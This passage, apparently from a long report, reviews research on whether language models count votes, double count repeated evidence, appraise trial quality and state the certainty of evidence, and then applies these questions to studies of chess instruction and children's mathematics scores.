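Much of this effect may have come from formatting, since four records have more headings and labels than one. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a control in which both versions had six slots and exactly the same length, with the words in either one slot or four. The effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points. It was positive in all 16 comparisons, but the confidence interval included zero in four of them.

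Another of their experiments is closer to vote counting. The model first reads two records against a claim and one in favour. The researchers then either repeat the favourable record until there are four copies or add three different favourable records. Both changes turn a 2–1 count against the claim into a 4–2 count for it. In the four models that received the full set of tests, the copies moved decisions by 9 to 49 points, which was 69% to 96% as much as the different records did. Telling the models to count each source once reduced this effect by at least 5 points in only three of eight comparisons.

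Not all the models behaved like vote counters, though. In a test with invented products, four texts based on one marketing brief were more persuasive as separate records for three models but less persuasive for Mistral-7B. The order of the records could matter even more. For Qwen3-8B, giving four independent sources a record each instead of merging them raised their side's share by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order. A vote counter would give the same answer in either order. These models were sensitive to the overall layout of the evidence, of which the number of records was only one part.

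All six models in the study were open-weight and had 4 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size), compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek V3.

### Double counting when the sources are known

A model cannot properly discount repeated evidence unless it can recognise it. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave six models the information needed to do this and compared their answers with an exact solution.

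In one problem, a statement is equally likely to be true or false. Two sources send three reports each, and every report has a 65% chance of being correct. All six reports say the statement is true. The prompt also states how strongly errors are linked between reports from the same source.

If the errors are independent, each report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Six reports give odds of 41 to 1, a probability of 98%. If each source sends the same report three times, there are only two pieces of evidence, and the probability is 78%. If the errors in a source's reports are partly correlated, its extra reports add some evidence, but less than reports from new sources would.

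| Link between a source's reports | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Correct probability for the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 83% |
| 1 (identical) | 1 | 78% |

Across 2,976 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities within 0.001 of the exact answer in all but two cases, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one.

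Other models double counted repeated reports. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three identical reports about as much weight as 2.9 independent ones, when they should have counted as one. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave them the weight of 3.4 and 5.5 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna instead stayed too close to the starting probability. The models may differ partly because Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while the researchers had turned reasoning off for Haiku and Luna.

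A common fix is to tell the model to count each source once. Opus and Sol followed this instruction exactly, which made their answers worse whenever the extra reports contained some new information. In the example with independent errors, the rule lowers the answer from 98% to 78%. Haiku's answers improved when the reports were strongly linked and got worse when they were weakly linked. The same trade-off would arise with papers. Five articles about one trial should count as roughly one source, but five trials from one laboratory each contain new data, even if they share some flaws.

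Papers do not state a number for how closely they are linked. Given exact figures for the link, Opus and Sol both matched the exact answer on all 998 problems. When Shao and colleagues replaced the figures with verbal descriptions, Opus came within 0.001 of the exact answer on 319 problems and Sol on 435. The other answers are not necessarily mistakes, because the exact answer used figures the models no longer had. Both models still gave agreeing reports less relative weight when the link was stronger.

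*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes a similar test with news reports of false claims about invented people. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims when three outlets carried identical text, and all of them when the wording differed. A note explaining that the reports were reprints of one story affected Gemini's answers, but not those of two models that ran locally. Without such a note, treating differently worded reports as separate evidence is partly reasonable. But articles about the same trial also tend to differ in wording, so an assistant should match them by registration number instead of relying on the model to recognise that they describe the same trial.

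### Reversed abstracts

Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, tested whether models reject false evidence. They gave seven models or model versions the abstracts behind 81 medical meta-analyses and had each write a conclusion. Three AI judges scored the conclusions from 0 to 5 for how well they matched the published ones.

The researchers then used a language model to reverse the findings in every abstract. If the original abstracts reported that chess lessons improved mathematics scores, the new ones would describe the same study design and methods but report that the lessons did not improve scores.

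| Model | Title only | Original abstracts | Reversed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.10 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 2.00 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.60 | 2.58 | 0.98 |

None of the seven models scored above 1.19 with the reversed abstracts. Ha and colleagues conclude that models combine false claims into coherent but false conclusions and cannot reject misinformation.

The low scores do not establish this, because it is doubtful that the models should have rejected the abstracts. The prompt limited them to the material provided and ruled out outside knowledge. The researchers had also asked for medically plausible reversals, and since they reversed every abstract, the set contained no obvious conflict between true and false findings. A human reviewer following the same instructions would probably have reached the same false conclusion. The judges compared each answer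 with the original meta-analysis, so a model that summarised the reversed abstracts accurately was bound to score badly.

Rejecting evidence because it contradicts what a model learned in training can also be harmful. For example, a model that had learned from the early ivermectin analyses would dismiss the later trials that found no benefit. A better answer would report what the abstracts found and warn that these findings conflict with earlier research, but the prompt discouraged such a warning.

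The test also can't show whether models count votes. If every abstract points the same way, a vote count, a pooled estimate and a verdict that accounts for study quality will all point that way. Reversing only some of the abstracts would have been more informative.

There is better evidence that models can use information they have already judged to be wrong. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models proposed answers to problems in arithmetic, logic and science. In one example, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137 instead of 127. On the logic problems, models that had correctly judged a proposed answer to be invalid still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time. An assistant might likewise recognise that a trial is flawed when asked about it and still rely on its result. However, Kawada and Kellis tested proposed answers, not collections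 of studies.

### Which behaviours have been shown

| Behaviour | Models | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate when fewer studies match the review | 24 models from 2025 or earlier | Shown, but vote counting is only one possible cause |
| Swayed more by rewordings of one page than by separate pages | Four models, including one version of Gemini 2.5 | Shown when every passage opposes the model's first answer, and weaker when passages conflict |
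| Swayed by copies of a record | Six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters | Shown directly |
| Swayed by splitting the same words into more records | Four of those six models | Shown, with some reversals |
| Double counting reports even when the prompt explains how they are linked | Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B | Shown in an artificial problem, where Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol avoided it |
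| Judging a scientific question by the number of papers on each side | None | Inferred from the results above |

None of these experiments gave a model real studies of different sizes and checked whether its answer followed the count or the pooled estimate, so the case that language models count votes in this sense is indirect. It is fairly strong for small models, which often treat repeated text as additional evidence. For the leading models of 2026, the most relevant result suggests the opposite, since two of them weighed linked reports almost perfectly when the prompt explained the links.

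When a search returns both a meta-analysis and the trials it includes, AI research assistants rarely explain the overlap. A strong model might work it out from the text, but these experiments do not show how often it would.

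## Whether language models can judge and state the strength of evidence

Giving sound studies more weight is harder than counting votes, because an assistant has to judge how far to trust each study, decide how much each result should change the answer, and tell the reader how certain the answer is. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately.

### Appraising a single study

Vowels and Cummins designed the appraisal system Kurate so that people can trace its judgements. When a fact requires interpretation, one of Kurate's language models must link it to a specific passage in the paper, protocol or registration, or mark it as unavailable.

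The worked example for Kurate is SPRINT, a 2015 trial that compared a standard blood pressure target with a lower one in 9,361 people at high risk of heart disease. Kurate found that the researchers had registered the trial eleven days before it began and had planned to enrol 9,250 people. The main outcome in the paper matched the registered one. SPRINT therefore got full marks for statistical power, preregistration and the absence of selective reporting. It lost a third of the marks for causal identification because the paper was not fully explicit about blinding or allocation concealment.

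The total is a weighted average of eight such scores. SPRINT's total is 0.92, and an A requires 0.83. If SPRINT had switched its main outcome and received the lowest possible score for selective reporting, its total would have fallen only to 0.77, which is a B. Kurate's separate check for serious problems is meant to catch such trials. It ruled out 2,287 of 4,347 papers, and selective reporting or uncorrected multiple testing contributed to 59% of those exclusions.

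Kurate extracts facts fairly well. Its agreement with expert labels, corrected for chance, was 0.94 on trial protocols and 0.81 on published results. An individual expert scored 0.89 and an earlier automated system scored 0.80. The comparison may overstate how well Kurate performs, because Kurate covers at most 15 of the benchmark's 119 questions, and those are probably easier than average. Vowels and Cummins have not yet compared its grades and exclusions with experts' judgements, or checked whether it gives the same paper the same grade twice.

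Other teams have tested whether models agree with people about how much a trial's flaws matter. In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) took 50 trials from 50 published meta-analyses and compared the original reviewers' ratings on Cochrane's RoB 2 tool with those of their own panel and of OpenAI's o3 model, which received the full text of each trial report. The tool rates each trial as low risk of bias, some concerns or high risk. Kappa in the table is another measure of agreement corrected for chance.

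| Raters compared | Same overall rating | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and the study's panel | 46% | 0.23 |
| o3 and the original reviewers | 36% | 0.14 |
| The panel and the original reviewers | 54% | 0.36 |

The model rated 17 trials as high risk, compared with 11 for the panel and 6 for the original reviewers. The panel agreed with the model on only 5 of those 17.

Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, compared four models' ratings with published human ratings. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.06 and 0.13 on 100 trials rated with RoB 2, and between 0.27 and 0.39 on another 100 rated with the older RoB 1. The models were also inconsistent, with a kappa of only 0.34 to 0.52 between their first and second ratings of the RoB 2 trials.

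Low agreement with people does not prove that a model is wrong, because nobody knows the true ratings. According to Nyrhi and colleagues, trained reviewers typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 with each other on RoB 2, which is not much higher than the models' agreement with people. In the study with o3, people agreed with each other more than with the model, but with 50 trials the difference could be due to chance.

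The choice of model can still change an answer. OpenAI's o3 identified 55% of the trials that human reviewers had rated at high risk of bias on RoB 2, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 identified 5%. An assistant that left out high-risk trials would therefore pool quite different evidence depending on its model, just as reviewers of the heparin trials could change their conclusion by choosing a different quality scale.

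Some of these faults may have practical fixes. All four models failed to retrieve public trial protocols, even when they were instructed to and had found the registration number. Kurate avoids this problem by collecting such documents with ordinary software before any model reads them.

Breaking a judgement into smaller questions may also help. RoB 2 leads reviewers to each judgement through more specific questions. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that models answered 83% of these questions correctly. The models' judgements for whole categories of bias matched Cochrane's 65% of the time and the study's own reviewers' 74% of the time. The two sets of human judgements also differed significantly from each other.

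*Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) used a different tool, ROBUST-RCT, which has six core items. In the preprint, *Assessment of Bias in Clinical Trials with LLMs Using ROBUST-RCT*, the models' agreement with the human consensus ranged from 0.46 to 0.69, though on a measure that often gives higher values than kappa. The human reviewers also agreed with each other more than is usual with RoB 2, so part of the difficulty may come from RoB 2 rather than from the models.

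The models in the o3 study and the four-model comparison date from spring 2025, and current models may well do better. But even a better model cannot closely match human ratings when people disagree with each other about them.

### Spin in abstracts

Spin is wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. For example, some antidepressant papers reported success in their abstracts when the drug had failed in the trial.

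*Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) describes an experiment in which models interpreted the same trial results from abstracts with and without spin. The models were more susceptible to spin than clinicians and medical researchers, at least in cancer research. They could detect spin accurately when prompted to, but it still influenced their interpretations and carried over into their plain-language summaries.

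Spin is a particular problem for tools that read mostly abstracts. If it influences a stance label, a tally will count the authors' enthusiasm as evidence. The experiment included some simple precautions that may help.

### How much each result should change the answer

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested how models combine several results. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, has about 96,000 hypotheses from three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells depend on, and which genetic variants are associated with human traits.

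One hypothesis might be that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. Researchers have already tested this directly, but Igoe and colleagues withhold that result from the model and give it up to 16 related ones, such as the effect of a similar drug or of the same drug on other cells. They ask the model for the probability that the hypothesis is true before it gets any evidence and again after each result.

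Suppose the model starts at 50% and moves to 80% after reading that a similar drug strongly lowered the gene's activity. The odds rise from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1. The model has treated this result as having a Bayes factor of 4 in favour of the hypothesis. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, in units called decibans:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(new odds / old odds) = 10 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 6 decibans

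Logarithms are convenient because the weights of independent results add. A second independent result of the same strength would bring the total to 12 decibans, which means odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

The Brier score measures how accurate the probabilities are. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. A model that answers 80% scores 0.04 if the hypothesis is true and 0.64 if it is false. A forecaster who ignores the evidence and always answers 50% scores 0.25.

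| Forecaster | Chance of ranking a true hypothesis above a false one | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | 0.277 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 0.288 |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 66% | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-30B, after training | 77% | 0.193 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could often tell which of two hypotheses was more likely, but their probabilities were less accurate overall than a constant 50%. This can happen when a model's probabilities are too low on average. If a model gave every true hypothesis 30% and every false one 10%, it would rank them perfectly, but with equal numbers of each its Brier score would be (0.49 + 0.01) / 2, or 0.25, the same as a constant 50%.

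Both models tended to give probabilities that were too low. This was partly understandable, because Igoe and colleagues had selected the hypotheses so that half were true, while the original datasets are less evenly balanced. Telling the models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but their rankings worse, so the starting point was not the only problem. Opus 5 did beat the constant forecast on genetic associations, with a score of 0.202.

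Igoe and colleagues also checked whether each result changed the models' probabilities by the right amount. On average, supporting results raised them and contrary results lowered them, as they should. But almost every model made changes that were too large, and the untrained Qwen3's were about eight times too large. If the example's 6-deciban change from 50% to 80% were twice as large as it should be, the model should have moved only to 67%. Part of the apparent overreaction is probably noise, because a model that writes its probability as text can give a different number when asked again.

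Despite these large individual changes, Opus 5's probabilities had moved an average of only 1.4 decibans towards the truth after 16 results, equivalent to going from 50% to 58%. Some models also gave indirect evidence too much weight. In the drug experiments, Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries across many genes than to specific measurements that were more relevant to the hypothesis.

In the experiment on double counting, Claude Opus 5.5 combined reports almost perfectly when the prompt stated how reliable and how closely linked they were. EDB-Bio gives no such figures, so a model has to judge how informative a result about a related drug is. A research assistant reading real papers faces the same problem, which seems much harder than the arithmetic.

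#### Training on the Brier score

Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, with rewards based on the Brier score. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it considers correct. Suppose 70% of hypotheses with a certain pattern of evidence are true. Answering 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, answering 50% gives 0.25, and answering 100% gives 0.30. Lower scores are better, so both excessive caution and excessive confidence make the score worse.

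Training cut the model's Brier score from 0.334 to 0.193, better than either Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The average gap between its stated probabilities and how often hypotheses were true fell from 31 percentage points to 3. After training, it also changed its probabilities by about the right amount in response to individual results. Another version, trained to produce a number directly instead of writing it as text, had a better Brier score of 0.177 but still changed its probabilities more than twice as much as it should have. A model can therefore make a good final forecast without weighing each result correctly.

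The benefits of training only partly carried over to new subjects. When Igoe and colleagues trained versions on two areas of biology and tested them on the third, these versions kept more than half of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration may have carried over mainly because half of the hypotheses in every area were true. An assistant trained this way on drug experiments might learn to avoid extreme probabilities about chess lessons without learning which chess studies to believe.

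### Grades that models give when asked

A model could also judge the evidence well but fail to tell the reader how strong it is. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) looked for this failure in 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models read one-sentence medical claims and graded the evidence behind each as high, moderate, low or very low.

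Tayebi Arasteh also recorded the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. He fitted a simple formula to predict each claim's grade from these numbers, using about 14,000 claims with known grades, and tested it on 3,093 others. For a typical model, the formula was right about 47% of the time. When the same models had to state a grade, they were right about 22% of the time, which is no better than guessing among four options. Six of the 22 models could not give usable grades without examples.

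The study concludes that models carry unexpressed information about the strength of evidence, but its own checks indicate that this signal came mostly from vocabulary that tends to accompany each grade, not from a general understanding of evidence. A classifier that used only the words and letter patterns in each claim predicted the grades better than the hidden states did, scoring 79 against 72 on a scale where 50 is chance. Adding the hidden states to the classifier did not help. When Tayebi Arasteh fitted the formula to two grading systems and tested it on a third, it did no better than chance.

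The 47% is also a weak result in itself, because 49% of the test claims had the grade "low" and someone who always answered "low" would have been right more often.

The models also probably lacked the information they needed to state the right grade. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of single trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's automated risk-of-bias score compared with the others'. A sentence about a trial's findings rarely reveals how well the researchers ran the trial, so an expert would struggle to grade the claim too. The study gives good reason to distrust a grade that a model assigns after seeing only a claim, but it does not show how well a model can grade evidence it has read.

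### Answers that are worded too strongly

*EvidenceAgentBench* tests that ability better, because its agents can look up the evidence before they answer. It has 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. An agent searches two medical databases, reads abstracts and submits an answer that includes the effect size, the certainty of the evidence on the GRADE scale, any harms and the sources. Four open-weight models with 28 to 125 billion parameters answered every question three times, for 780 runs in total.

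Another language model scores each answer against a rubric. An answer earns three points for the right direction of effect, two for the estimate and its confidence interval, two for a certainty rating within one level of the review's, and one for wording that fits the certainty. The right wording is a plain statement for high-certainty evidence, "probably" or "likely" for moderate, "may" or "might" for low, and "very uncertain" for very low. For example, if there is moderate-certainty evidence that repeatedly offering small children a vegetable helps get them to eat it, the answer should be that this "probably" helps. An answer loses six points for citing a source that the agent never retrieved.

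The agents usually got the substance right. Depending on the model, they missed the direction of effect in 3% to 7% of runs and the certainty rating in 2% to 4%. But their wording did not match the certainty of the evidence in 19% to 33% of runs, and 78% of these mismatched answers were worded too strongly.

Runs lost the point most often when the evidence was low-certainty (48%, compared with 10% for high-certainty evidence). A typical faulty answer rated the certainty as low but stated without qualification that a treatment makes little or no difference, so a reader who skipped the rating would think the question was settled.

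The score may overstate how wrong some of these answers are. Nearly half of those marked as too strong were plain statements of little or no difference, and experts may decide that such wording is acceptable. The rubric also accepts a rating one level off but requires the wording to match the review's exact level. An agent that rated low-certainty evidence as moderate and wrote "probably" would lose the point for wording, even though the wording fit its rating.

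Abdurrahman Gumus, the engineer who created the benchmark, drafted the rubrics. As of late November 2026, physicians were still reviewing them and had not graded any answers. A second AI judge from a different model family agreed with the first on 94% of decisions and found mismatched wording about as often, but two models can make the same mistakes. The test did not include the leading commercial models.

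Whether an agent found the current review made a large difference. An answer failed if it scored below 60% of the available points.

| Use of the current review | Answers | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Read it | 639 | 15 (2.3%) |
| Found it but did not read it | 16 | 2 (12.5%) |
| Never found it | 114 | 34 (29.8%) |

All 15 failing answers that used the review would have passed on content alone but were penalized for their citations. In a different kind of failure, an agent read a 2020 Cochrane review and did not look for the newer reviews that had replaced it, although they were noted in its database record. The agent reported low-certainty evidence, whereas the current review had found high-certainty evidence of no difference.

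Questions whose reviews are hard to find may also be harder to answer, which could explain part of the gap. But on the 42 questions where some runs read the review and others did not, the runs that read it scored 0.32 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports the view that an assistant should look for an existing review first. However, 18% of the answers that used the review still overstated its conclusions.

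Gumus also tested the agents on 40 of the questions with the reviews hidden and only earlier studies available. Average scores fell from 0.82–0.88 to 0.32–0.57. In 43 of 160 runs, the agent never answered, mostly because it kept searching until it reached the limit on messages. When three of the models repeated 24 of the questions with twice the limit, two improved by about 0.29, but most of the gap remained.

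The types of error also changed. In a sample of 17 failed answers from this test, ten gave a lower certainty than the review and only two overclaimed. The ten accurately reported the evidence the agents had found, but that evidence was incomplete. Closing the whole gap may be impossible for any agent, because the earlier papers do not always contain enough information to reconstruct the reviewers' pooled estimate and certainty rating.

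## What an honest answer about the evidence should contain

A research assistant can describe the evidence accurately and still mislead readers who misinterpret its words or percentages. Experiments suggest that such misreadings are common, although no experiment seems to have tested a display like the Consensus Meter.

### How people read evidence

Cooper and Rosenthal (1980), in *Statistical versus traditional procedures for summarizing research findings*, gave students and academics seven studies of whether women persist at tasks longer than men. Of those who reviewed the papers in the traditional way, 73% concluded that there was probably or definitely no support for the claim, compared with 32% of those who combined the results statistically. These were trained readers with time to study the papers, so someone who glances at a list of conflicting papers is unlikely to do better.

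One reason may be that people treat a non-significant result as if it showed no difference. Blakeley McShane and David Gal tested this in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?* (2016). They told researchers about a trial in which one group of cancer patients lived for an average of 8.2 months and the other for 7.5, and asked which group in the trial had lived longer. Most researchers answered correctly when the p-value was 0.01, but most did not when it was 0.27, although the averages were the same.

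Percentages cause a different problem, because readers have to work out what they are a percentage of. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Forecasters mean that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow, but many people thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. New York was the only city where a majority chose the forecasters' meaning. A "41% yes" about chess is even harder to interpret, since few people have had to make sense of a share of retrieved papers.

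People treat a percentage of agreement as a reason to believe something. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) told more than 10,000 people in 27 countries that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The participants raised their estimates of the agreement and became slightly more convinced and more worried, but the message did not directly increase their support for public action. This effect is welcome when the percentage reflects what experts know. The meter's percentages could have the same effect on a parent's beliefs about chess, even though nobody has surveyed the experts on that subject.

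Readers can misjudge even an accurate tally when an example from each side appears next to it. In a 2016 experiment, Derek Koehler gave people the exact numbers of economists who agreed and disagreed with various claims. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at telling the claims that nearly all the economists accepted from those that divided them. An assistant that quotes one paper for and one against could have this effect even if it gives the right numbers.

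Verbal hedges are unreliable. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed sentences from climate reports to people in 24 countries. When the scientists wrote "very likely", meaning a probability above 90%, readers typically gave a lower figure. Their estimates were closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the words.

Some writers leave out uncertainty because they fear losing the reader's trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. A numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, if at all, while a vague statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower reduced it more. An assistant therefore has good reason to give a range rather than add "more research is needed".

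### GRADE's wording and the IPCC's two ratings

GRADE's guidance gives reviewers standard sentences for reporting both the size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence. If reviewers had moderate certainty that chess helps a little, they would write that it "probably improves mathematics scores slightly".

The percentage of papers that support a claim doesn't convey the size of the effect or the certainty of the evidence. GRADE's wording also puts the certainty in the same sentence as the finding, so a parent who forwards "chess probably makes little difference" to a school passes on both.

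The weakest word in the system is "may", which signals low certainty. "Chess may improve mathematics scores" is true even if chess has no effect on them, and an enthusiast can read it as encouragement. Readers also can't tell from "may" whether the studies were few, badly run or in conflict. An assistant can fix this by giving the main reason for the rating, in about ten words.

Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance, authors rate evidence and agreement separately, whereas GRADE combines them. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they express it on another scale, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

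These ratings distinguish cases that look alike in a tally. If three small trials all favour chess, a meter shows 100% "yes", but in the IPCC's terms the evidence is limited and the agreement high. If forty good trials conflict, the evidence is robust and the agreement low. A reader should expect the next large trial to change the verdict in the first case, and should expect the second to need an explanation of why the results differ.

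A 2010 review by the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, found that some IPCC authors had used the panel's earlier scales to assign high confidence to statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to be proved wrong. An assistant could make the same mistake by expressing high confidence that "chess can benefit some children", which hardly any result could contradict. Before rating a claim, the assistant has to make it specific enough that evidence could contradict it.

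GRADE's format suits most questions people ask a research assistant, because they usually want to know what something does and how sure they can be. The IPCC's separate ratings are more useful when the evidence is too varied to pool, or when people disagree about how to interpret it.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that apply to such answers. The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks five kinds of answer from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

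This ranking rewards a model for being sure only when it is likely to be right, but it doesn't account for hedges that fit every outcome. "Chess may help some children" will never turn out to be wrong, so a model could avoid the bottom of the ranking with uninformative sentences like this.

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to express exactly as much confidence as it has and to base that confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when the result conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. Anthropic also treats deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty.

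Official positions on teaching chess in schools differ from the evidence. *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Academic and Non-Cognitive Outcomes* (Islam, Lee and Nicholas, 2019) notes that the European Parliament has expressed a favourable opinion of chess courses in schools and that Armenia has made chess compulsory in primary schools. An assistant that deferred to these positions would probably tell parents that chess helps.

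Letting a model disagree with official bodies is risky, though. A model that disagreed with the IPCC after reading ten abstracts would almost certainly be wrong. A model should disagree only when it can cite better evidence than the official body used, and it should also report the official position so that the reader can compare the two.

### What the chess studies found

*Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled 24 studies with 5,221 young people. Those who had chess lessons scored 0.38 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.25 higher in reading. The mathematics test in the invented example has a standard deviation of 15, so the gain on it would be almost 6 points.

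Sala and Gobet did not trust this result, because none of the studies had an ideal design. Most compared children who learned chess with children who got no new activity. Any new activity with a keen instructor may motivate children, so this comparison cannot show that chess itself made the difference. Researchers call this a placebo effect and can test for it by giving the comparison group another new activity.

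The largest trial, held in England in 2013–14, involved 100 schools and 4,009 pupils aged nine and ten, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools*. Schools in the chess group gave their pupils 30 hours of chess lessons, usually in place of subjects such as music or PE. Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2017) found no evidence of an effect on mathematics, reading or science scores a year after the lessons ended (*Does teaching children how to play cognitively demanding games improve their educational attainment*).

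The Independent reported in its headline that chess does not make children cleverer. This is a stronger claim than that the trial found no evidence of an effect, and whether it is fair depends on how small an effect the trial could have detected. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (2019) covers 141 large school trials, whose confidence intervals were 0.30 standard deviations wide on average. If the English trial was about that precise and its estimate was close to zero, it would rule out a lasting gain of 6 points but not a gain of 2.

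*The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* (Sala, Foley and Gobet, 2017) gives two reasons to doubt the English result. The pupils took the tests a year after the lessons, while earlier studies had mostly tested children straight away, so a short-lived gain could have faded. The mathematics test was also rather easy. About half the pupils scored above 75%, which left little room for improvement. Foley works for the charity that delivered the lessons, but both points are reasonable. They weaken the evidence against a short-term gain more than the evidence against a lasting one, and most parents presumably want a lasting gain.

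Two Italian experiments dealt with the placebo problem. The larger one, reported in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability* (Sala and Gobet, 2017), compared 53 children who learned chess with 82 who learned draughts and 98 who had only their usual lessons. On a six-question mathematics test, the adjusted averages were 1.64 for chess, 1.75 for draughts and 1.83 for usual lessons, and the differences were not significant. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives an interval for the effect of chess from about 0.5 standard deviations worse than usual lessons to 0.2 better, so a modest benefit remains possible.

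The smaller experiment compared three classes with 52 children in total. One class learned chess, one learned the board game Go, and one had ordinary lessons. The chess class again did no better than the class with ordinary lessons. But each group was a single class, so any difference between the groups could be due to the classes' regular teachers.

#### Studies that are hard to label

A trial in Bangladesh shows how little a stance label can capture. Islam and colleagues randomly chose eight of 16 rural schools to receive about 30 hours of chess lessons. Nine or ten months later, the chess group's mathematics grades in a national exam were higher by 0.71 on a five-point scale, with a p-value of 0.03. But the researchers had tested many outcomes, and the difference was no longer significant after they corrected for this. A mathematics test taken just after the lessons had also shown no significant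 difference.

According to the abstract, chess improves mathematics scores, but this result is less conclusive after the correction. According to the paper's conclusion, it is weak evidence at best. A language model could reasonably classify this trial as "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no".

*Your move* (Rosholm, Mikkelsen and Gumede, 2017) studied 482 pupils in five Danish schools. Head teachers chose which classes got chess, so the assignment was not random. The chess classes gained 0.10 to 0.18 standard deviations more in mathematics than the others, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for the pupils' backgrounds and schools. The researchers still call the results encouraging, so the paper would probably count as a "yes" in a vote count.

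Chess replaced one of the four weekly mathematics lessons in these classes, so equal scores in the two groups would have meant that an hour of chess taught as much mathematics as an hour of mathematics. In the English trial, chess replaced music or PE, so equal scores mean that it taught no extra mathematics. A tally would count equal scores in either trial as a "no".

Rosholm and colleagues also describe an Italian trial in which researchers randomly assigned 931 pupils to chess with specialist instructors, chess with their own teachers, or no chess. Only the children whose instructors taught general problem-solving strategies improved. So the randomised evidence is not entirely negative, although Tay was right that it is more negative than the rest.

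Even a label for study design can mislead. Consensus puts systematic reviews in its top tier, and *Chess as an Educational Tool* (Giouvantsioudis, 2024) would qualify. The review covers 12 studies, the newest from 2016, and omits the English trial. It also counts votes incorrectly. After naming two studies as exceptions, it describes "the remaining eleven" as positive, although only ten remain.

#### Missing and exaggerated results

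*Chess Instruction Improves Cognitive Abilities and Academic Performance* (Blanch, 2022) reviewed 45 studies with 12,705 participants and found an average effect of 0.57, larger than in the 2016 meta-analysis. But the studies of school results had lower statistical power and more publication bias than those of cognitive ability, and Blanch considered the evidence for academic benefits especially doubtful.

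When researchers compared meta-analyses on 15 psychology topics with large replications, they found that the meta-analyses had overestimated the effects by a factor of about 2.6. If the chess studies overestimated the gain in mathematics by as much, it would fall from 0.38 to about 0.15, or 2 points. This is a rough estimate by analogy, not a correction based on the chess studies themselves. It is also about the largest lasting gain that a trial as precise as the English one could miss.

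Whether a gain of 2 points would be worthwhile depends on the comparison. ChessBase's *Chess instruction in schools* uses a benchmark of 0.40, which half of all educational interventions supposedly reach. A gain of 0.15 would fall well short of that, but it would be more than double the average effect of 0.06 in the 141 large trials. The large trials are the better guide, since small studies tend to overestimate effects.

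### Five answers to one question

Someone who holds each of the five views could give a parent one of these answers.

| View | Answer |
|---|---|
| Count | Of 17 papers, seven say yes, two possibly, four mixed and four no. |
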